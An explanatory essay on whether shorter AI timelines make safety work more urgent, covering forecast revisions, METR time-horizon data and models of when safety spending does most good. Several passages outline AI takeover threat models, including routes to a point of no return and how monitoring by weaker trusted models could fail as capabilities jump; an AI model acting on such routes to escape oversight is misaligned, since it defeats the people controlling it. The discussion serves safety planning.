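# Shorter AI timelines: whether they make safety work more urgent, and whether it is too late to influence the course of AI

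## How AI timelines have moved, and what "more urgent" and "too late" mean

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. People who work on AI safety, the research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, use timelines to choose careers, plan research and decide how quickly to give money away. Several prominent forecasts moved to earlier dates during 2026, some by years. Some readers concluded that safety work now matters more, while others concluded that nobody can steer the technology any longer, or that charitable money has come too late.

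### A timeline is a probability distribution

Forecasters usually quote one year, most often the median, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. But their forecasts spread probability over many years, and different changes in that spread can move the median by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people) a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2042. New evidence then moves her median to 2035. If the whole distribution has moved three years later, she now gives AGI a 10% chance by 2031, and a plan made for 2028 is much less useful. If the distribution has only become wider, she may still give it a 10% chance by 2028 and have moved probability to the 2040s and 2050s instead, in which case the plan is as useful as before.

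Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a change of this kind in August 2026. His model gave a 70% chance that AI would take over coding at the leading company by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%. This moved ten percentage points from the years before 2030 to the years after 2035 and left the probability for the years between roughly the same.

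These distributions also have long right tails, because a future event could be decades away but can't happen before today. The most likely year (the mode) therefore tends to fall before the median. Several newspapers confused the two when they covered the group's new model in early 2026. They compared the mode of its old forecast with the median of the new one and reported a delay. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Halstead corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*.

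### The measured trend: METR's time horizons

Many forecasts rely on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long people take to complete a large set of tasks and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

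On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months. METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that steady rate, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about twenty months, by the summer of 2028.

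In May 2026, METR called its own time-horizon measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November, the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

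The horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is around twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that the horizon on real workplace tasks may fall even further below the one on METR's suite. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which puts their 50% horizon at a few hours rather than a week. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

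Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data of this kind from OpenAI and Google as proof that forecasts built on METR's chart are badly misleading, and he finds the gap between chart and workplace growing every month. The data support his claim that agents handle shorter tasks at work than the chart suggests, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October, against 23% of tasks half as long in March, so the length they could manage at a modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the length they manage 80% of the time, which grew far more slowly from June to October. The 80% figure matters to a company that wants to hand work over without checking it, but may not matter to a researcher who can throw away failed attempts.

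### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, which may lie years apart. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. This is close to automated AI R&D, when AI systems can do all the research and engineering needed to build better AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

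| Date of revision | Milestone | Forecaster | Earlier median | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | late 2029 | median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | early 2032 | median mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | end of 2028 | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | about 2030 | median 2027 |

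The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April shift. New models had kept to the faster trend on METR's chart, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one. With a steady four-month doubling, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every data point and still differ by years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also raises the possibility that some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and others because they doubt that benchmarks mean much.

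By August the AI Futures Project wanted a better basis for its forecasts than time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Its preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about twenty-one months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

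The weakest part of the forecast is its starting value for uplift. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it believed was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part, while an Anthropic staff survey gave 4. In the same formula, a starting value of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The group was somewhat reassured that forecasts based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, but the same few people chose the parameters for each method, and they conceded that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

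The November revision was much larger and was based mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. This surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of that size by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher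 in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take ten times as much research labour. AI capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, with no extra computing power for experiments, a speed-up of *x* requires *x*² as much labour, or four to nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to ten. If AI already multiplies researchers'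 labour by ten, and better AI raises that multiple again, progress could compound quickly.

The evidence for this chain of reasoning is thin. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material allowed several interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in their own speed, close to Cotra's ten, but in informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence.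 Lifland and colleagues ran half a dozen extrapolations, with dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but nearly all of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's ratings of itself, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Others moved their timelines in the same direction but reached different estimates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat a mere possibility as the baseline. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that he expects much faster gains within a year or two.

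Larger groups give later dates, partly because they answer different questions. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the same survey asked about the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same outcome, the date was 2116, almost seventy years later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

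On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028. The forecast is for when a single system will pass a fixed set of tests, including a form of Turing test and an old Atari game, and a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable models of its time) has little reason to build a system for exactly that set. Such a date also drifts later without any evidence of slower progress, because each month without the event rules out the earliest dates and shifts their probability to later ones. Someone who gives the event the same chance in every coming year moves their median date one year later for each year that passes without it.

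### Learning that AI will come sooner, and making it come sooner

"Timelines have been pulled earlier" can mean that forecasters have revised their estimates or that someone has sped up AI development. A forecaster who reads METR's assessment and moves her median from 2030 to 2027 has learned something about a process already under way. A lab that doubles its training budget, or uses its models to do its own research, makes AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would.

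Only the discovery that less time is left helps people decide where to put effort. Even if an hour of safety work now achieves more than people had thought, it does not follow that shortening the time left would do any good. A doctor's hour does more good during an epidemic, but that is no reason to start one. Someone can believe that short timelines raise the value of safety work and also oppose everything that shortens them. Lifland and colleagues take this position, inferring from their new dates that an industry-wide pause has become incredibly urgent.

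Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore don't show whether governments or companies could slow development down. Citing such a forecast for 2027 as proof that a slowdown is impossible is circular, because the forecast already assumes that no slowdown happens.

### Five claims inside one question

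"More urgent" and "too late" each bundle together claims that can be true or false separately:

- People must do the work sooner.
- The next unit of work is worth more.
- Someone can still change the pace of AI development.
- Someone can still change its direction, meaning the kinds of system that companies build and who controls them.
- Charitable money can change the pace or the direction.

Shorter timelines are almost enough on their own to show that safety work must happen sooner, because a safety technique loses most of its use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. They do not establish how valuable that work is. A student who learns that an exam is tomorrow rather than next month must study tonight, but an hour of study tonight may raise the grade less than an hour that was part of several weeks of study. Influencing the pace of AI is also different from influencing its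 direction. A government might fail to slow the labs but still force them to accept outside inspectors, and a year's pause might end with the same companies training the same kinds of model. Laws or public pressure could also work even if grants had become too small to matter.

People who compare charitable causes commonly estimate the value of additional work by multiplying three factors. *Importance* is the good that solving the whole problem would do. *Tractability* is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. *Neglectedness* is the percentage increase that a given amount of extra money provides. An extra $1 million raises a $100 million budget by 1% and a $1 billion budget by 0.1%. The product is the marginal value, which is the good the next million would do given what others already spend.

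Shorter timelines affect these factors in different ways. The newsletter Multiplier reports two reasons from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to expect early work to count for more. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have started working on the problem by then, so it will be more neglected. It may also be more tractable, because today's companies, techniques and political leaders will probably be the ones that matter. But some useful work, such as training a generation of researchers or negotiating a treaty, takes years however much anyone spends on it.

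*Leverage* is the expected effect of a given effort if a particular timeline is correct. The value of a plan is the sum of its leverage on each timeline, weighted by that timeline's probability. A short timeline with a modest probability can account for most of that value if effort achieves much more on that timeline than on the others.

Multiplier considers someone who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028 and would then be 40% more effective each year until 2036. If transformative AI is certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because five years at 1.4 times the effect match seven years of ordinary work. The answer changes with a probability distribution over arrival dates, and also with the better question of when the important decisions about AI will be made. Greenblatt's forecasts imply a roughly 25% chance that AI research is fully automated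 by September 2028, but he places only about 15% of the important decisions before 2029, with 45% between 2029 and 2036 and 40% later. On those weights, the degree gives up 15 points of importance during the years of study and gains 18 afterwards (40% of 45), so it is narrowly the better choice. It becomes the worse choice if effort before 2029 has three times the leverage, which is the newsletter's crude guess.

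### The point of no return

Under Greenblatt's weights, many of the decisions that matter come after AI has passed its well-known milestones. Kokotajlo has argued that the chance to influence those decisions may end well before they are made. In *The date of AI Takeover*, he writes that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, might follow only years later.

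Kokotajlo describes three ways this could happen. A lab may hold an unreleased superhuman AI that it does not know how to align (make it pursue what its makers intend), while rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Or weaker AI systems may spread through the economy and earn so much that political opposition blocks any slowdown, even though safety techniques lag far behind. Or AI that is good only at persuasion may make public debate so tribal that no government or company takes the risk seriously. In all three cases, people lose their chance to influence the course of AI while no AI is in charge. Kokotajlo adds that this influence may also shrink over several years, and may already have begun to.

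Under this idea, "too late" is a claim about influence, so a date for AGI cannot establish it. The claim is also hard to test, because the day could pass unnoticed. When Lifland wrote in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, someone replied by asking whether this had already happened three months earlier, in an exchange reproduced by thezvi. In the same exchange, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of power. Forecasts of the point of no return therefore need to define it, at least as much as forecasts of AGI need to define AGI.

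A claim that it is too late also has to specify for whom. Kokotajlo's definition refers to what a particular group of people can still do, and different groups run out of options at different times. A lab's board can stop a training run this week, but a legislature may need a year to pass a law. A foundation's grants to doctoral students take about five years to produce results, so they may come too late for a 2027 timeline, while its emergency grants and a new law could still take effect in time.

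## The case that shorter timelines make safety work more urgent

People who still have options must decide which timeline to prepare for. Many AI safety researchers choose an early one, even if a late one is more likely, because they expect their effort to achieve much more if AI comes soon. If they are right, a forecast of earlier AI puts more probability on the timelines in which safety work does the most good.

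### Why effort may achieve more if AI comes soon

The argument begins with the claim that safety work is more neglected if timelines are short. If AI systems take over AI research in 2028 rather than 2045, researchers and officials will have seventeen fewer years to work on the problem, so one person's work in 2026 will be a much larger share of the total. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) summarises Greenblatt's version of the argument, which adds that if timelines are longer, world leaders will probably start to take notice, and existing projects will have more time to produce results.

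Short timelines are probably more dangerous as well. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that if AI automates AI research early, it will improve faster afterward. Many plans for controlling a powerful model use weaker, already trusted models to monitor it and help train it. If capabilities jump quickly, the trusted models may be too far behind to do this. On the other hand, an early superintelligence would probably be developed from today's models, which learn from human text and may be unusually easy to train in line with human values.

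Safety work can prevent more when the danger is greater. If the chance of an AI takeover is 5%, no project can reduce it by more than five percentage points, whereas at 50% a very good project might reduce it by ten. This only holds up to a point, because if the chance were 99%, another research team might make almost no difference.

Safety work is also easier to target if AI comes soon, because today's companies, techniques and political leaders will probably still be the ones that matter. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how these could change by 2035. The leading companies may have gone under when a bubble burst, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a chip industry that overtakes its rivals. The techniques could change as well, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

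Finally, preparing for AI too early does less harm than preparing too late. Someone who prepares for 2028 can use the extra years to adjust if AI comes later, but someone who prepares for 2040 gets no second attempt if it comes sooner. A comment on *Broad Timelines* adds that work for short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work for long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. Short-timeline work on methods of monitoring AI models plausibly stays useful, but research that depends on details of today's models is less likely to, because a new way of building AI could make it obsolete.

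### Which kinds of work belong early

Ord's earlier advice was to leave most direct research for later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he asked when people should do different kinds of work to reduce existential risks, meaning threats that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential. His main reason for waiting was that people see problems far in the future poorly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may discover that the danger came from another kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

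Other considerations favour starting early, but mostly for other kinds of work:

- *Course setting* means working out which problems to tackle. A correction made early saves more misdirected effort.
- *Self-improvement* includes education, political influence and better-run organisations. Whoever gains these early can use them for longer.
- *Growth* means attracting people and money. Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
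- *Serial depth* applies to research whose stages must follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper must. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much if done immediately. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. He therefore recommended putting more effort into growth and course setting over the next decade, and more into direct research in later decades.

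The decade Ord set aside for growth ended in 2024, so by his schedule direct research should now have a larger share. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific progress. The definitions differ, but his median is only two years earlier than the survey's, so most of the case for switching to direct work comes from the twelve years that have passed. Forecasts for 2027 make the case much stronger because, if they are right, a movement has almost no time to grow and the problem is already about as visible as it will ever be.

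### Why uncertainty favours preparing for an early date

Ord later added a note to his essay crediting the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with a consideration the essay had missed. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argues that people who don't know when a risk will arrive should do more direct work early than they would if they planned only for the most likely date.

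His argument starts from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe will cost between $100 million and $100 billion, and that the true figure is equally likely to fall in each of the three tenfold ranges between them. Spending $1 billion then gives a one-in-three chance of success, and spending $10 billion gives a two-in-three chance. Going from $100 million to $1 billion adds the first third for $900 million, while adding the second third costs another $9 billion. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of total spending, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is everything people will have spent by the time they need the solution. Cotton-Barratt derives a similar rule for whole research fields, whose many problems differ in cost and benefit.

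The total *x* depends on the date. Many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that arrives in 2060, but only those working now can prepare for AI that arrives in a few years. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with AI arriving in the fifty years after that ("later"). In his direct-value model, the value of a unit of work on the soon case, divided by the value of a unit on the later case, is:

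(*p*<sub>soon</sub> / *p*<sub>later</sub>) × (*n*<sub>soon</sub> / *n*<sub>later</sub>) × (*r*<sub>later</sub> / *r*<sub>soon</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total amount of work each case will receive before its deadline. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Although they thought AI was four to five times as likely to come later, work on the soon case was about three times as valuable by their estimates.

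The direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model instead assumes that each field grows exponentially and that raising its size by 1% today leaves it 1% larger from then on. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same however large the field becomes, but it takes less work to produce when the field has received less work so far. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work as the earlier one. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

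Shorter timelines largely remove this disagreement. If the other medians stay the same, the direct-value model favours the soon case when that case has more than about 6% of the probability shared between the two cases, and the growth model favours it above 25%. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ran until 2035, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters put far more than 25% of their probability before that year. Ord probably does too, since he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years and a 50% chance by 2038.

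The estimates were rough, however. Only five people estimated relevance and total work, and their answers for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the probabilities held at their median, the lowest answers lower the direct-value ratio to 0.15 and the highest raise it to about 20. Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

Another reason to start with the early date is that work on the later one can continue after the early one has passed. Suppose a research team thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, and wants to spend equal time preparing for each case. If it splits the first five years evenly and AI does not arrive, it will spend the next five entirely on the later case, which will end up with three times as many hours. To give both cases equal time, the team must spend all of the first five years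 on the early one.

### A worked example

A simplified version of the direct-value model shows how a change in forecast affects the value of additional safety spending. Suppose AI may come early, when people will have spent $1 billion on safety, or late, when they will have spent $10 billion. Assume that returns are logarithmic and that success matters equally in both cases. If *p* is the probability of the early case, the next unit of money is worth *p*/1 if it helps only in the early case, (1 − *p*)/10 if it helps only in the late case, and the sum of the two if it helps in both.

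| Probability of early AI | Helps only if AI is early | Helps only if AI is late | Helps in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Early-focused work is the better choice whenever early AI is more than about 9% likely. If a forecaster raises her probability of early AI from 20% to 40%, early-focused work becomes twice as valuable, and work that helps in both cases becomes 64% more valuable. Work that can only help in the late case loses a quarter of its value, so shorter timelines don't raise the value of all safety work.

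If the cost of making AI safe lies between $100 million and $100 billion, as in the earlier illustration, the same change in the forecast lowers the overall chance of success from 60% to 53%, because the world is now more likely to face the problem after spending only $1 billion. But an extra $10 million that helps in both cases now adds about 0.07 percentage points to that chance, up from 0.04. Someone can therefore consistently become more pessimistic about the outcome and more convinced that their work matters.

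Much of the result comes from the assumption that people will spend ten times as much if AI is late. If they spent only twice as much, work that helps in both cases would be worth 0.60 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.70 at *p* = 0.4, an increase of 17%. If they spent the same amount, the forecast would not affect the work's value.

The example also assumes that nobody else reacts to the new forecast. Suppose the news that raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 also leads governments and donors to double their spending in the early case, to $2 billion. Early-focused work is then worth 0.4/2, or 0.20, the same as before the news, and work that helps in both cases is worth 0.26, slightly less than before. The gain in marginal value therefore goes to people who act on a forecast before others do.

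The example's assumption that the stakes are equal in the early and late cases matters less to the result than its assumption that a dollar is equally usable in both. Forethought estimates that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50% more when AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027. Even a 50% increase raises the late-case value at *p* = 0.2 from 0.08 to 0.12, still well below 0.20. The assumption about usability matters more because some projects take years to produce results, which may come too late if the deadline is early.

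### If returns do not diminish

The neglectedness argument depends on each additional dollar doing less good than the one before. If every dollar did the same amount of good, the amount already spent would not matter, and early AI would deserve extra attention only if it were more dangerous or easier to prepare for than later AI. Cotton-Barratt noted that his models' results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

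Some tasks do have constant returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a back garden, where the last hour achieves about as much as the first. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns may be less common than people assume, and that even where they exist, money doesn't necessarily do more good on neglected problems. A problem may be neglected because it is nearly impossible to solve. The safety problem in 2028 might be like this, with fewer people working on it but also fewer ways for them to help.

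Returns can also diminish more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. But for GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly on global health, it has modelled the value of the next dollar as inversely proportional to total spending raised to the power 0.375. A power of 1 would give logarithmic returns, and a power of 0 would give constant returns. The choice of power makes a large difference in the worked example.

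| How returns behave | Value of a late-case dollar relative to an early-case one | Work that helps in both cases, as *p* rises from 20% to 40% | Early-focused work is better when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (power 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 50% |
| Slowly diminishing (power 0.375) | 0.42 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 30% |
| Logarithmic (power 1) | 0.10 | 0.28 to 0.46 | 9% |

With GiveWell's figure, late-focused work is better at *p* = 0.2 and early-focused work is better at *p* = 0.4. Shorter timelines still favour early-focused work, but they have to shorten a fair amount to change anyone's decision.

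The logarithmic figure is probably closer for research, though the evidence comes from other fields. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys attempts to fit an equation that researchers have applied to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. In this equation, a technology *A* grows at the rate θ*A*<sup>−β</sup>*I*<sup>λ</sup>, where *I* is research effort. A positive β means that each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the one before, which fits evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. If doubling the effort at any moment doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1), the equation implies that each doubling of all the effort so far eventually multiplies the technology by the same factor. The return on effort is then logarithmic for anyone who values each percentage improvement equally.

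However, some safety work isn't research into unknown problems. Running an established set of tests on each new model, or reading logs of what AI agents did, may be closer to clearing rubbish. Neglectedness gives little reason to do more of this work in the early case, but there may be other good reasons.

The argument would suffer most if making AI safe had a large, predictable cost that must be paid before anything works. The Global Priorities Project, a research group that included Cotton-Barratt, pointed out that the logarithmic rule can fail when a problem combines a part of unknown difficulty with a part that is certain to take a lot of work. Suppose that making AI safe requires at least $2 billion of engineering, whatever researchers discover. In an early case with only $1 billion of spending, the next million would achieve nothing. The early case would still be more neglected, but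 the money would do more good in the late one.

### How much extra weight to give the early years

Anyone who accepts the argument still has to decide how much extra weight early years deserve. *Timelines to what?* proposes valuing work three times as much if the important decisions come before 2029 as if they come between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much if they come after 2036. Applying these multipliers to Greenblatt's estimates of when those decisions will be made changes each period's share considerably.

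| When the important decisions come | Greenblatt's estimate | After weighting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The multipliers alone move the years before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest, and they have a weak basis. They come from the median answers to a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which publishes the newsletter. The survey asked a slightly different question. tlevin calls reusing its answers crude, says of the multipliers "Quite possibly these are totally wrong", and considers the arguments for larger and smaller ratios about equally good.

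Some decisions don't require a precise multiplier. Before any weighting for leverage, the master's degree was only slightly the better choice, so it becomes the worse one if the early years have more than 1.2 times the leverage of the years up to 2036. Someone who thinks the true figure is 2 instead of 3 should still skip the degree. The multiplier matters more to a donor deciding how much to respond to a changed forecast. If it reflects only how much others will have spent, a threefold difference in leverage means that spending in the late case of the worked example is $3 billion instead of $10 billion. Raising the probability of early AI from 20% to 40% then makes work that helps in both cases 29% more valuable, less than half the increase in the original example.

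How much weight early years deserve also depends on how many people already prioritize them. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that too few people were preparing for early AI, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely event will usually look foolish afterwards. In 2026, Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society are still preparing too little, and he urges them to hedge more. He told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one. *Timelines to what?*, however, suggests that the field's present division of effort may not be far from the weighted shares.

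Another comment on *Broad Timelines* disputes that the field hedges well. The commenter argues that too many people are trying to solve alignment and too few are trying to gain more time, even though alignment is less likely to succeed the sooner AI comes. The commenter also complains that research on problems other than alignment almost never explains how anyone would solve them on a short timeline. If the commenter is right, the field may put a lot of effort into preparing for early AI and still neglect the projects that would help most if AI does come early.

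The worked example gives a rough test of when early-focused work has received enough. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, early-focused work is the better choice until the ratio of spending in the early case to spending in the late case equals the ratio of their probabilities. At *p* = 0.4, with $10 billion of spending in the late case, that point comes at about $6.7 billion in the early case. Applying the test to the real field would require knowing what everyone is working on, which Ord admits is hard to find out.

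## The case that effort achieves more if AI comes later

Giving the early years extra weight makes sense only if effort does more good when AI comes soon. The philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's note on leverage. They accept that the problem would be more neglected and probably more dangerous if AI came early. But they think the usual argument leaves out what people could do with more time, and how good the future would be if humanity survived.

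They compare three dates for automated AI R&D, setting aside how likely each is. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American labs will very likely be responsible, and the world will look much as it does now, with little use of AI in government and no binding international agreement on AI. By the end of 2035, AI at least as good as today's will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and China may have overtaken the United States. By the end of 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and people who work on AI safety will have had twenty more years to prepare.

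### Survival, and what survival is worth

People can improve the long-run future by making an AI takeover less likely, or by making the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. In MacAskill and Taylor's model, the expected value of the future is *P* × *K*, where *P* is the probability of avoiding a takeover and *K* is the value of the future without one, on a scale from 0 (no better than a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Work that changes only *P* adds (increase in *P*) × *K*, and work that changes only *K* adds *P* × (increase in *K*).

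Suppose *P* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.3. A project that cuts the risk of takeover by two percentage points adds 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. A project that raises the value of the future by 0.02 adds 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

Arguments for focusing on short timelines usually consider only how much anyone can raise *P*. But if AI in 2027 would lead to a worse future than later AI would, even without a takeover, each percentage point of survival is worth less. A higher risk of takeover also makes work on the quality of the future less valuable. If the risk is 60% instead of 20%, work to prevent coups has a 40% chance of mattering instead of 80%.

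### What more years would bring

With more time, researchers can train other researchers, and money can earn a return. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can and who fund much of AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and six to fifty-five times as large in 2045. Such growth can also reverse. Donors had committed $46 billion by 2021, but $16.5 billion of that was to come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the next year. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the version of the note posted for discussion, explains that the 25% figure leaves out the FTX money.

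Growth helps less if everyone else's efforts grow too. With logarithmic returns, a group's influence depends on its share of all the work. If the community grows sixfold by 2035 while total spending on safety grows tenfold, its combined effort will achieve only about 60% as much as it would have in 2027. The community's growth is therefore most useful for problems that governments and other donors would ignore even with more time.

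Better understanding doesn't have this drawback, because a discovery made by one group helps the others. If AI arrived in 2035 or 2045, there would be eight or eighteen more years for work in science, philosophy and mathematics, some of it with help from AI. Researchers began to study dangers such as AI-assisted coups and the gradual loss of human influence, as AI takes over more work, in depth only in the last few years. With another decade, they might find much better ways to prevent them.

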